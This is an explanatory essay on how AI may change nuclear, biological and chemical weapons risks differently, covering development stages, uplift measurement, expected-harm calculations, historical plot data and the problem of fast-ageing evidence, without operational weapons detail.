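# How AI affects nuclear, biological and chemical weapons risks differently, and why the difference is hard to assess

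## What are these weapons, and where could AI make a difference?

Governments usually classify nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction, but the three have little in common physically. A nuclear weapon is an explosive, a biological weapon spreads disease or toxins, and a chemical weapon is a poison. In recent years, officials and researchers have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes any of them easier to obtain or more likely to be used.

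AI raises different concerns for different weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, states that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Its chapter on malicious use has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear weapons. Nuclear specialists worry instead about the use of AI in systems that support early warning and targeting. Several nuclear-armed states are already testing or deploying AI in such systems, as Bajema and Zarka (2025) note in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

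### The three weapons

A nuclear weapon releases energy from the nuclei of atoms. To make one, a state needs fissile material, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* defines as material whose nuclei split when slow neutrons strike them. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei, and under the right conditions the reaction sustains itself. Nuclear weapons use particular forms of uranium and plutonium, almost none of which exists in nature in a usable form. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a review of US strategy, producing weapons material takes large industrial plants that no non-state group could build and run. Obtaining the material is the hardest step for a group without state backing.

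Nuclear weapons and nuclear power share some science, though the overlap is fairly narrow. Five of the 31 countries with active nuclear programmes (China, France, India, Japan and Russia) have chosen to use plutonium in reactor fuel. They, or a country they hire, must first extract it from spent fuel, which is the same process a state would use to get plutonium for weapons. The rest of the field is tightly regulated, has few commercial firms compared with biology, and changes slowly.

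Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons that living things produce) to cause deliberate harm. Many pathogens occur in nature, and laboratories keep them for legitimate research. Filippa Lentzos, writing in Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2025), argues that the main difficulty is handling and processing living organisms and producing them at scale, rather than obtaining them. Organisms evolve and react to their surroundings and handling, so a weapons programme needs a long period of trial and error. A pathogen is not a weapon by itself, and Lentzos points out that the scale of harm depends on the agent, the means of delivery and the setting of the release.

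She argues from history that if biological weapons were as easy to make as many analysts suppose, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. That is a good reason to doubt claims that anyone with a laboratory could make them. But the record comes almost entirely from a time before capable AI, so we can't tell from it whether AI makes these weapons easier to build. Biology also has a far larger civilian side than nuclear engineering. Drug companies, farms, universities and start-ups use much of the same knowledge and equipment as weapons makers, and improve both for their own purposes.

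Whether a chemical legally counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The same drum of liquid can therefore be an industrial supply or a chemical weapon, depending on why someone holds it. Munitions designed to release toxic chemicals also count as chemical weapons.

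Anyone trying to make a chemical weapon must obtain precursors, many of which governments control, and work with substances that may kill the people producing them. Marc-Michael Blum, who wrote the chemical part of the compendium by Reinhold and colleagues, stresses that the attacker must then disperse the chemical effectively. Besides being highly toxic, the chemical needs physical properties that suit a weapon. Blum notes that states produced and stockpiled fewer than ten such agents in significant quantities during the cold war, and he infers that designing an effective chemical weapon may be as hard as designing an effective drug. The overlap with civilian industry is again large, since the chemical and pharmaceutical industries use many of the same reactions, machines and skills.

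Policy documents often add a fourth kind, radiological weapons, and call the group CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Teaching material from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium distinguishes them from chemical weapons because they cause harm through radiation rather than a chemical reaction. Bajema and Zarka leave out radiological weapons and compare the other three.

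### From an idea to a weapon

To make that comparison, Bajema and Zarka divide the development of any of the three weapons into five stages, which they also used in their study's survey of experts.

1. Research and development: the scientific work behind the weapon, from basic research to applying the results in pilot and larger-scale production.
2. Acquisition: obtaining source materials, specialised equipment and the facilities for production.
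3. Production: moving from small-scale work to making the critical materials and components in quantity.
4. Weaponisation: turning the material into a usable weapon, which may involve stabilising an agent, or designing, assembling and testing a device.
5. Delivery: developing or acquiring a reliable means of getting the weapon to its target.

A programme has to get through all five stages, so AI help at one is worth little if the project is stuck at another. A group with excellent advice on nuclear design still has no weapon without fissile material, which, Bajema and Zarka observe, AI cannot produce. In biology, Lentzos places the main difficulty at handling and scaling up. Faster research would not remove that difficulty, but AI help with the practical work could make a large difference. So the same AI model, giving equally good help, might change one project's prospects and do almost nothing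 for another's.

### The kinds of AI involved

Most of today's AI uses machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to capture patterns in large amounts of data, so developers don't have to write out every rule. Engineers have used this method for decades, including in weapons research. Discussions of AI and weapons are usually about a newer and more varied set of systems.

The best-known general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on text from across the internet, and the models can then explain a scientific article, write computer code or suggest why an experiment failed. They can also give a false answer in the same confident tone as a true one. Bajema and Zarka point out that users need to know a subject well to notice these errors, which makes the models less helpful to the people who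 know least.

Developers train specialised scientific tools on scientific data for narrower tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic or designing a protein. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Designs from such tools often fail in practice, so a laboratory still has to test them. There is no sharp line between these tools and general-purpose models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3 and several other biology models as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks. The narrower label is more helpful for comparing weapons, because a model trained on proteins may be versatile within biology but is of little use to a nuclear engineer.

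An AI agent is a general-purpose model connected to tools, such as a web browser, memory and other software, so that it can plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. Agents can now run biological AI tools and operate laboratory equipment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025. Someone who can't use a specialised program may therefore be able to ask an agent for its results in ordinary language. It is unclear how much this adds to the risk, because few researchers have studied it. Agents also bring AI closer to physical work. Bajema and Zarka see a similar link between AI and physical work in machines that already depend on digital instructions, such as 3D printers, drones and equipment for making DNA.

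Not everyone can use all of these systems. A wealthy state can hire specialists, collect secret data and build a model for its own purposes, while a small group will mostly have to use what companies offer to the public, with whatever safeguards those companies have included.

### Beginners, experts and practical skill

An AI model's uplift is how much better people do at a task with its help than with a stated alternative. Suppose that ten beginners try to bake a loaf of bread with the help of an AI model, and ten others try with an internet search engine. If seven of the first group succeed and five of the second, the model's uplift over the search engine is two more successes per ten people.

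The figure depends on what the AI is compared with. Compared with a good cookbook, or a neighbour who bakes, the same model might show no uplift. Writers also define uplift differently. Bajema and Zarka define it as help that makes novices and less skilled people more capable, though their appendix also applies the term to trained scientists and state programmes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an uplift study as one that compares how well people perform with AI and with some baseline, such as internet access alone. The second definition is more useful because it applies to any user and because anyone quoting a result has to say what the AI was compared with.

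AI extends what skilled or well-funded people can do, which Bajema and Zarka call raising the ceiling. A model will not improve a professional baker's ordinary loaf, which is already excellent, but it might help her develop a new kind of bread or run a large bakery with less waste. How much AI helps beginners is a poor guide to this effect. A protein-design tool could baffle a novice but be valuable to a state laboratory, and a test with only novices would miss that value.

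A recipe can tell a beginner to knead dough until it is elastic, but recognising the feel of it takes practice. This is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. It matters for all three kinds of weapon, and sources disagree somewhat about how far AI can replace it. Bajema and Zarka argue that AI can pass on experts' advice and suggest fixes, but cannot supply the dexterity and judgement of an experienced technician. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes further, stating that general-purpose models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, partly because they can now give advice in real time over video and audio.

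The two positions are closer than they look. A model shown a picture of a flat loaf may well identify the mistake, which once took an experienced baker, but it still cannot fold the dough. How much a person still has to learn will vary with the task and may shrink. Bajema and Zarka themselves expect AI to take on more hands-on work as developers combine it with robots.

### Making a weapon and deciding to use one

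Everything above concerns AI helping someone make a weapon. The other route to harm is AI affecting a decision to use a weapon that already exists.

This second route matters mostly for nuclear weapons, because states keep them ready. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. They had deployed about 4,012 of these with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. These weapons have already passed through all five development stages. Only the human decision to use them remains, and the people who make it rely on sensors, analysts and communications to understand what is happening. Alice Saltini, also writing in the compendium by Reinhold and colleagues, sees some benefit in using AI to gather and sort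 intelligence for nuclear command and control, the arrangements through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. She also sees grave risks, because AI systems can be unreliable, hard to interpret and open to cyberattack, and an error in a crisis could lead to escalation.

No government is known to keep biological or chemical weapons on alert, as some do with about two thousand nuclear warheads. International treaties ban both kinds of weapon, and nearly every state has joined them. However, the biological treaty has no system for verifying compliance, and Blum warns that a state can hide a small chemical programme fairly easily. AI could still affect government decisions about these threats, for example if it were used to fabricate reports of an outbreak or a chemical attack that pushed a government into retaliating.

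Grouping these weapons together can hide this difference. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives all CBRN risks one profile, in which a person intends harm, a capable model helps, and the path to the attack is direct. This profile suits the paper's one worked example, which is biological, but not a nuclear crisis in which a faulty warning misleads officials who never wanted a war. In such a crisis, the danger comes from AI that performs badly, and nobody has to intend harm.

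The sentence "AI increases the risk from weapons of mass destruction" has the same weakness. One reader may take it to mean that a chatbot helps a beginner with the early stages of making a chemical weapon. Another may think of a state laboratory using a protein-design tool, or of software that sorts warnings of a missile attack. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence. Bajema and Zarka therefore advise policymakers to stop talking about the "impact of AI" in general and to name the type of tool, the data behind it and the outcome they mean. To be checkable, a claim would also have to name the weapon, the person using the AI, and what that person could have done without it.

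## What must be measured before two weapons risks can be compared?

To compare two weapons risks, an analyst has to put them on the same scale. The usual way is to multiply three quantities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take the number of times a year that someone sets a harmful chain of events in motion, the chance that the chain runs to its end, and the harm that follows if it does. For attacks, the formula is:

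*Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm if successful*

Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, each has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 50 people. The expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 50, or five deaths a year. This is a long-run average, in which about nine years in ten have no deaths and about one in ten has 50.

The same formula can cover a nuclear crisis if an "attempt" includes events that nobody planned as an attack, such as a false warning of incoming missiles. The chance of "success" is then the chance that leaders respond by launching their own missiles. An analyst who counts only terrorist plots would miss this risk.

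AI's effect is the change in this product from a baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm with and without AI for each type of attack, then adds up the differences. AI can change any of the three terms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the same method to cyberattacks, calls these changes volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a better chance of success) and target uplift (the ability to hit larger and better-defended victims). A test of whether AI helps people with a laboratory task is mainly evidence about the chance of success.

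Before calculating any risk, an analyst has to choose a baseline and specify how people get access to the model. Murray and colleagues use attackers with little or no AI as the baseline, while OpenAI's safety framework uses the tools available in 2021. To account for access, Anterola and colleagues multiply AI-enabled harm by a factor. This factor is 1 for a model open to the public through a company's servers, is lower when access is restricted, and can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download and alter.

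Comparing risks also requires a common unit of harm. Anterola and colleagues measure harm from cyberattacks in dollars and harm from biological attacks in casualties, and converting between them means putting a dollar value on a life. Deaths or casualties would work as a unit for comparing weapons, though either leaves out contaminated land and economic damage.

### Ratios and differences

An analyst can state AI's effect as a ratio (the risk with AI divided by the baseline) or as a difference (the risk with AI minus the baseline), and the two measures can rank weapons in opposite orders. In a hypothetical case, weapon A causes 10 expected deaths a year without AI and 30 with it, while weapon B causes 1,000 without AI and 1,200 with it. A ranks higher by ratio, because its risk triples while B's grows by a fifth, but B ranks higher by difference, with 200 extra expected deaths a year compared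 with 20 for A.

Published estimates can produce the same reversal. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models epidemics that lone attackers or very small groups start with an engineered virus. Righetti estimates that the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year if AI could coach many more people through the laboratory work and planning. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts on human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities. AI's effect is larger in Righetti's estimate when measured as a ratio (nearly seven against five), but larger in the survey when measured as a difference (1.2 percentage points against 0.85). The two estimates don't contradict each other,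 because they concern different events and different AI capabilities.

The difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it is usually a better guide than the ratio for deciding where to spend money on protection, because it reflects how many more people would be harmed. Experiments more often yield ratios. A trial might show that AI doubles people's chance of succeeding at a task, but this adds only one in a million if the chance was one in a million to begin with, and ten percentage points if it was 10%. The analyst therefore needs to know the baseline, the chance of success without AI, to turn the ratio into a difference.

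### Capability and intent

The number of attempts depends on how many people could make one and how many of those want to. Bajema and Zarka argue that writing about AI and weapons focuses on capability and neglects intent. They think this inflates concern about AI and biology, where capability seems to be growing fastest, and draws attention away from chemical and nuclear risks. They point out that information useful for biological attacks has become easier to find over the past thirty years, yet few non-state groups have moved from interest to action. Such groups can also choose guns and bombs, which are easier to get, use and control.

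*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a database of attacks and plots by violent non-state groups from 1990 to 2024. The database contains 32 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear plots that the plotters are known to have given up. At least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons instead.

The reply to Bajema and Zarka is that intent is harder to observe than capability and can change quickly. Researchers can test what an AI model helps people do, but they cannot survey people who are hiding their plans. Binder describes a cell in Sydney that took directions from the Islamic State in 2017. Its members planned a chemical attack, switched to putting a bomb on an aircraft, failed, and returned to a chemical plan before the authorities stopped them. An analyst's assessment of the cell's intent would have changed at each stage. A government's intentions can also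 shift within a single crisis.

AI might also change intent by making an attack look more achievable. Most of the experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed think AI has little effect on most actors' willingness to develop and use biological weapons. Righetti, however, assumes that it makes some people more likely to try. In Righetti's model, among biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training who could make a dangerous virus, about 0.3 in a million try each year, with or without AI. Among people who could make one but have only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, AI raises the annual rate from 0.03 to 0.06 in a million.

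These rates are judgements, since nobody has measured them, but the model illustrates why both capability and intent matter. In the model, AI increases the number of people able to engineer a virus elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The estimated chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less inclined to try than the trained biologists were. An assessment based on capability alone would therefore have overstated the increase.

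Much of this disagreement depends on why attempts have been so rare. If hardly anyone wants to use these weapons, better tools will change little, but if people want to use them and expect to fail, AI could increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success. The 12 plots that switched to conventional weapons fit either explanation, and Binder calls for more research into why plotters give up. Bajema and Zarka are right that a capability nobody wants to use does no harm, but the fact that people held back when they could not have succeeded is weak evidence of what they would do with more help.

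### When stages multiply, and when one stage decides

The chance of success also has to be broken down by stage, because a weapons project must get through every stage of development. Suppose a hypothetical project has a 50% chance of getting through each of its first four stages and a 2% chance of getting through the fifth. If the chances multiply, its overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.125%, or one in 800.

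Now suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of the four easier stages to 90% but leaves the hardest at 2%. The overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.3%, which is about ten times what it was before.

Another analyst might assume that the hardest stage alone decides the outcome. The chance is then 2% both before and after AI. The two analysts have the same information about what AI does at each stage, but one reports a tenfold increase and the other reports none.

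The multiplication is valid, as Anterola and colleagues explain, provided that each figure is the chance of passing a stage for those who have already passed the earlier ones. The analysts disagree about whether people who get through the easy stages only because of AI are as good at the hard stage as those who would have reached it anyway.

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 groups, 200 are expert enough to pass every stage and the rest can never pass the hard one. Without AI, 625 groups reach the hard stage and the 200 experts succeed. With AI, 6,561 groups reach it, but the same 200 succeed. The success rate at the hard stage falls from 32% to 3%, which cancels the gains at the other stages. If the additional groups had been as able as the original 625, successes would have risen about tenfold.

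Time and money also matter, because they limit how often a group can try each stage. A group that can try a 50% stage five times has a 97% chance of passing it at least once, if the tries are independent. A patient, well-funded group is therefore already nearly certain to pass the easier stages, and AI can add little to them. A lone amateur with money for a single try is closer to the multiplying case.

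An analyst can also overestimate the difficulty of a stage by overlooking alternative routes. Anterola and colleagues note that there is more than one way to acquire a biological agent and more than one way to deliver it. If three independent routes each had a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 5.9%, so using the figure for a single route would understate the risk by almost two thirds.

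Whichever assumption is right, improvement at the hardest stage is the most important to watch for, because a 2% chance of success could in principle rise fiftyfold, while a 50% chance can at most double.

The single-bottleneck assumption best fits a nuclear project without state backing, because everything depends on obtaining fissile material. It fits less well for a state that already has the material and a large technical staff, because AI might save time at several stages. It does not apply to a decision to fire an existing weapon.

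For chemical weapons, multiplying the chances of success at each stage is a better first approximation. A plotter faces several moderate obstacles, and the historical record suggests that many plotters get past them, though few cause mass casualties. Help at any of several stages could therefore matter.

Biological weapons fall in between. Anterola and colleagues judge that AI already helps substantially with the stages that depend on information, but that the need for materials and practical skill still holds projects back. They call this reassurance "a monitored, time-limited assumption" because laboratory automation and biological design tools may be weakening those barriers.

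Forecasters seem to expect risk to rise less than beginners' skill. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong forecasting record. Respondents were asked to imagine a trial in which 25% of beginners with AI completed a set of laboratory tasks, against 5% of those without it. This fivefold increase in the success rate roughly doubled the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%. Part of the gap is probably due to the forecasts including laboratory accidents, which have little to do with what beginners can do.

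### The historical baseline

Estimating a baseline is hard even where attacks are common. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Analysts can check such figures against reports of break-ins. For sophisticated biological attacks there is almost nothing to check against, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that the numbers in a biological risk model are structured expert opinion. Murray and colleagues argue that the lack of recent biological attacks does at least put an upper limit on the risk.

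How low that limit is depends on how many people have tried. The best-known count comes from the Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database. Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced it in *Pick Your POICN* because earlier research had relied on a handful of famous cases. According to the project page for the database from START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research consortium, it covers attacks, failed attempts and plots with an ideological motive.

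*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses counts from the database to set thresholds for a trial of AI-assisted planning. It leaves out plots too vague to show a real intention and cases in which someone held an agent only to make threats.

| Field | Plots | Plots that led to use | Plots that led to 100 or more casualties |
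|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

In more than half the chemical plots, someone used an agent, but only 11 of those 214 uses, about 5%, caused 100 or more casualties. Carrying out an attack has been much easier than causing mass harm. The gap appears similar for biological weapons, where four of the 89 plots caused ten or more casualties and none caused as many as 100.

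Gupta and colleagues had no comparable list of nuclear plots, so they used a separate dataset on stolen material. It contains 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of these cases but not in the other four, or 17%. With so few cases, the true share of unrecovered thefts could be anywhere from about 5% to 39%. It may well be higher than the data suggest, because the dataset omits thefts that nobody noticed, and the material from those would not have been recovered. Even an exact figure would cover only the smuggling of material, which is far short of a working weapon, so it is not comparable with the chemical and biological rates.

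### How much the counts leave open

None of the 89 biological plots caused mass casualties (100 or more), but the chance of a plot doing so could still be as high as 3.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, all 89 plots would fall short of 100 casualties about one time in twenty (0.967^89 ≈ 0.05). The same calculation for the 42 radiological plots gives an upper limit of 6.9%.

The chemical rate is uncertain as well. Eleven cases out of 387 give 2.8%, but the data are compatible with a true rate between about 1.4% and 5.0%, which overlaps with the biological range of zero to 3.3%. If biological plots also had a 2.8% chance of causing mass casualties, there would still have been about an 8% chance of seeing none do so. The counts are some evidence that a chemical plot is more likely to cause mass casualties than a biological one, but not enough to be confident.

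If a trial showed that AI doubles the chance of success in both fields, the chemical range would become 2.8% to 10% and the biological range zero to 6.6%. The ranges would still overlap, so it would be as uncertain as before which risk is larger. It would also be uncertain which risk AI had increased more, because doubling a risk adds an amount equal to its baseline, and both baselines are uncertain.

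Including the number of attempts changes the comparison. Chemical plots outnumber biological ones by more than four to one, and they produced 11 mass-casualty attacks while biological plots produced none. Even at the 3.3% upper limit, 89 biological plots would have produced only about three. Chemical attacks on that scale have clearly been more frequent on this record, but expected harm also depends on the last term of the formula, the number of people harmed per successful attack. If the true biological rate were near the upper limit, a successful biological attack would need to harm only about four times as many people as a chemical one for the order to reverse.

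The uncertainty is wider than these ranges, which treat every plot as independent. Binder's updated figures cover 593 events, 284 of them attacks or attempted attacks, and the attacks are clustered. They peaked with the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaida in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. At least 43% of attacks took place amid an active insurgency. Plots by the same group share skills, suppliers and mistakes, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated plots. Some events also count under more than one weapon type, because the plotters explored both chemical and biological agents.

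### What is missing from the record

Binder's team works only from public sources, and their coverage is uneven. The Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998, but only two other events from 1990 to 2024. Americans are heavily represented among known perpetrators, which Binder attributes mostly to the openness of US courts.

Undetected plots could make the estimates too high or too low. Many people may have considered an unconventional attack and dropped the idea without anyone noticing. Counting them would raise the number of attempts and lower the success rate. Counting an attack that investigators mistook for an accident or a natural outbreak would raise the number of both attempts and successful uses.

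The database also leaves out most purely criminal cases. Binder describes a separate collection of 71 criminal events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Binder's list of individual perpetrators includes 12 people who each killed five or more victims, 203 in all. All 12 had a criminal motive, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Killing several people with a poison evidently does not take much expertise, so AI help may make little difference to attacks of that size.

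State programmes are a larger omission. POICN covers non-state groups, and Bajema and Zarka note that governments nearly always keep biological weapons programmes secret. Bajema and Zarka also expect technically strong states to gain the most from AI. An analyst who uses terrorist plots as the baseline therefore has no data on the actors whose maximum capability AI might increase the most.

The gap between recorded and expected deaths is largest for pandemics. Binder counts 546 known deaths from all the attacks in 35 years, or about 16 a year. Righetti's baseline estimate, which assumes no help from advanced AI, is 2,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers, more than a hundred times the recorded average. Both figures could be right, because nearly all of Righetti's expected deaths come from an event that has never happened but could kill millions.

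Past biological plots are weak evidence about that event. About half of the biological events in Binder's data involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. If the same share held among the 89 plots, only about 44 involved living agents or viruses, and zero such events in 44 plots is consistent with a rate of up to 6.6%. Many of those plotters were also probably not trying to start an epidemic.

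Estimates of epidemic risk therefore rest on judgement, and the judgements vary widely. Righetti's 90% range for the baseline runs from 146 to 35,000 expected deaths a year. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold spread. Both baseline ranges are far wider than the sevenfold effect Righetti attributes to AI.

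Weapons with the same expected harm can also differ in ways that matter to governments. A weapon that kills 100 people every year has the same expected harm as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million. A health service could plan for the steady losses, but not easily for a million deaths at once. A fair comparison would report the chance of a catastrophe as well as the expected harm.

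### A rich group that mostly failed

Binder suggests that failed plots may reveal more than successful ones about terrorists' abilities. The classic case is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that had plenty of money, wanted to kill on a large scale, and pursued both biological and chemical weapons.

According to the forum essay *AI and Cheap Weapons*, the cult grew biological agents but could not tell dangerous strains from harmless ones, and its biological attacks failed. It also made a nerve agent, which its members released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped, because impurities had weakened the chemical.

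The case is useful because one organisation pursued both chemistry and biology with roughly the same intent and funding. It got further with chemistry, which fits the pattern in the larger counts, but it is only one group.

The essay concludes that the cult failed because it misunderstood its weapons, and that expert help would have made the weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. The explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is a guess. A group that corrects one mistake still has to complete the remaining stages, and the cult made different mistakes in its two programmes. A competent adviser might have pointed out the wrong strain, but making a purer chemical would have required equipment and people able to carry out the advice.

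## How do unequal speeds of change affect an assessment?

Aum Shinrikyo made its nerve agent in the 1990s with chemistry from the 1930s. A group with the same aim today could use the same chemistry but take advice from an AI model released last month. Any assessment of AI and weapons has to combine fields that change at very different speeds, and this can make it wrong. Evidence about AI may be out of date by the time researchers publish it, and specialists in a slow-moving field may misjudge how much AI will change it.

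### Four fields, four speeds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests into one index of general capability. In September 2026 it estimated that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Earlier kinds of model had gained about 6 points a year. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index.

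The best model also changes often. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks.

Commercial biotechnology changes more slowly than that, but still quickly compared with most industries. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by 2022. Biologists have also taken up general-purpose AI quickly. According to an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before formal review) acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

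Chemical weapons have changed much less. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, and Bajema and Zarka observe that existing methods work well for many traditional agents, which leaves little reason to innovate.

Nuclear forces change the slowest. The United States first deployed its Minuteman III missile in 1970 and still relies on it. In 2020 the US Air Force signed the main development contract for its replacement, Sentinel, which it plans to operate into the 2070s. Every AI model in Epoch AI's September data was released after that contract.

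### How quickly results go out of date

Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack, using models from the summer of 2023, and published their results in January 2024. The results were still fairly current when they appeared, because the best models had barely improved during the delay of about six months. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-4 scores 126, and no model passed it until Claude 3 Opus did, by a fraction of a point, at the end of February 2024. The results are now out of date, since the best model of June 2026 scores 162.

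*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the second study, is a laboratory trial with beginners. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, again about six months after the testing ended. The best model on the trial's list at the start was OpenAI's o3, which scores 147. GPT-5, which scores 150, became available on 7 August, so participants had it for only about two weeks. By the date of publication the top score was 156, six points above GPT-5 and nine above o3, the best model available for most of the trial.

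Nine points is nearly half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two studies had similar delays, but one was barely out of date and the other was considerably so, which makes a result's age in months a poor measure of how outdated it is.

The index is only a rough guide to this movement. Epoch AI recalculates it as new models and tests arrive, and changed its statistical method in November 2026. Earlier scores can shift by a few points between versions, as Globaia notes, so an analyst should only subtract scores within one version. The index also measures general capability, not usefulness to a beginner at a laboratory bench, so nobody can convert nine points into a number of extra people who would have completed the trial's tasks. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top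 of the index.

Some parts of a result also go out of date faster than others. In the trial, models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one task. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology-specific systems make fewer such errors, so that finding could be out of date within months. Participants also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do things by hand. A model that answers questions more accurately would not necessarily change that. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case for the most advanced models.

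A finding that a model gives no useful help generally goes out of date sooner than a finding that it does, because the next model may help. Once a model does help, later models will probably help at least as much, unless companies add safeguards or the authorities block the route it helped with. Policymakers therefore have more reason to check the date on a finding of "no uplift".

Testing at different times can also distort a comparison between weapons. Suppose one team tests AI help with a chemical task using the best model of mid-2023, and another tests a biological task using the best model of mid-2025. If AI helps more with the biological task, the reason may be the field itself or the 21-point improvement between the models. Researchers tend to retest the weapons that worry people most, so those weapons usually have the newest evidence, which makes it easy to mistake the effect of a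 better model for a difference between fields.

Reviews of the evidence can also go out of date within months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated in February that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By July, Epoch AI had described a test in which models worked alone for weeks to rebuild real programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model scored 56%. The first measure concerns reliable success and the second a partial score, but a reader who took half an hour as the limit in July would have been badly misled. The report calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

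### Complacency and the opposite error

Bajema and Zarka warn that the difference in how fast AI and nuclear weapons change can lead to "dangerous complacency about AI risks among nuclear experts". Someone who has spent a career watching governments take twenty years to replace a missile may expect AI to take about as long to matter.

They don't measure this complacency, however. Most of the nuclear specialists in their survey thought that scarce data, practical skill and the complexity of production would limit AI's effect. That view could reflect complacency or be correct. To find out which, researchers would have to ask nuclear and AI specialists for dated forecasts about the same events, then score the forecasts against what happened.

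Experience of slow change in the nuclear field is a good guide to uranium plants, warheads and missiles, because the obstacles to changing them are physical and industrial. It is a poor guide to the software that analysts and commanders use, which a government can replace many times during the life of one missile. An expert could therefore be right that AI will not give a terrorist group a bomb and still worry too little about AI in nuclear command.

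Rapid progress in AI often won't speed up a slow-moving field to the same degree, and assuming that it will is the opposite error. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, two of them for calculation and design. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the programme still takes 8.2 years, or 18% less. Even if that part were instant, the programme would take eight years. In a two-year project with eighteen months of reading, planning and design, the same tenfold speedup would cut the total to about eight months, a reduction of about two-thirds.

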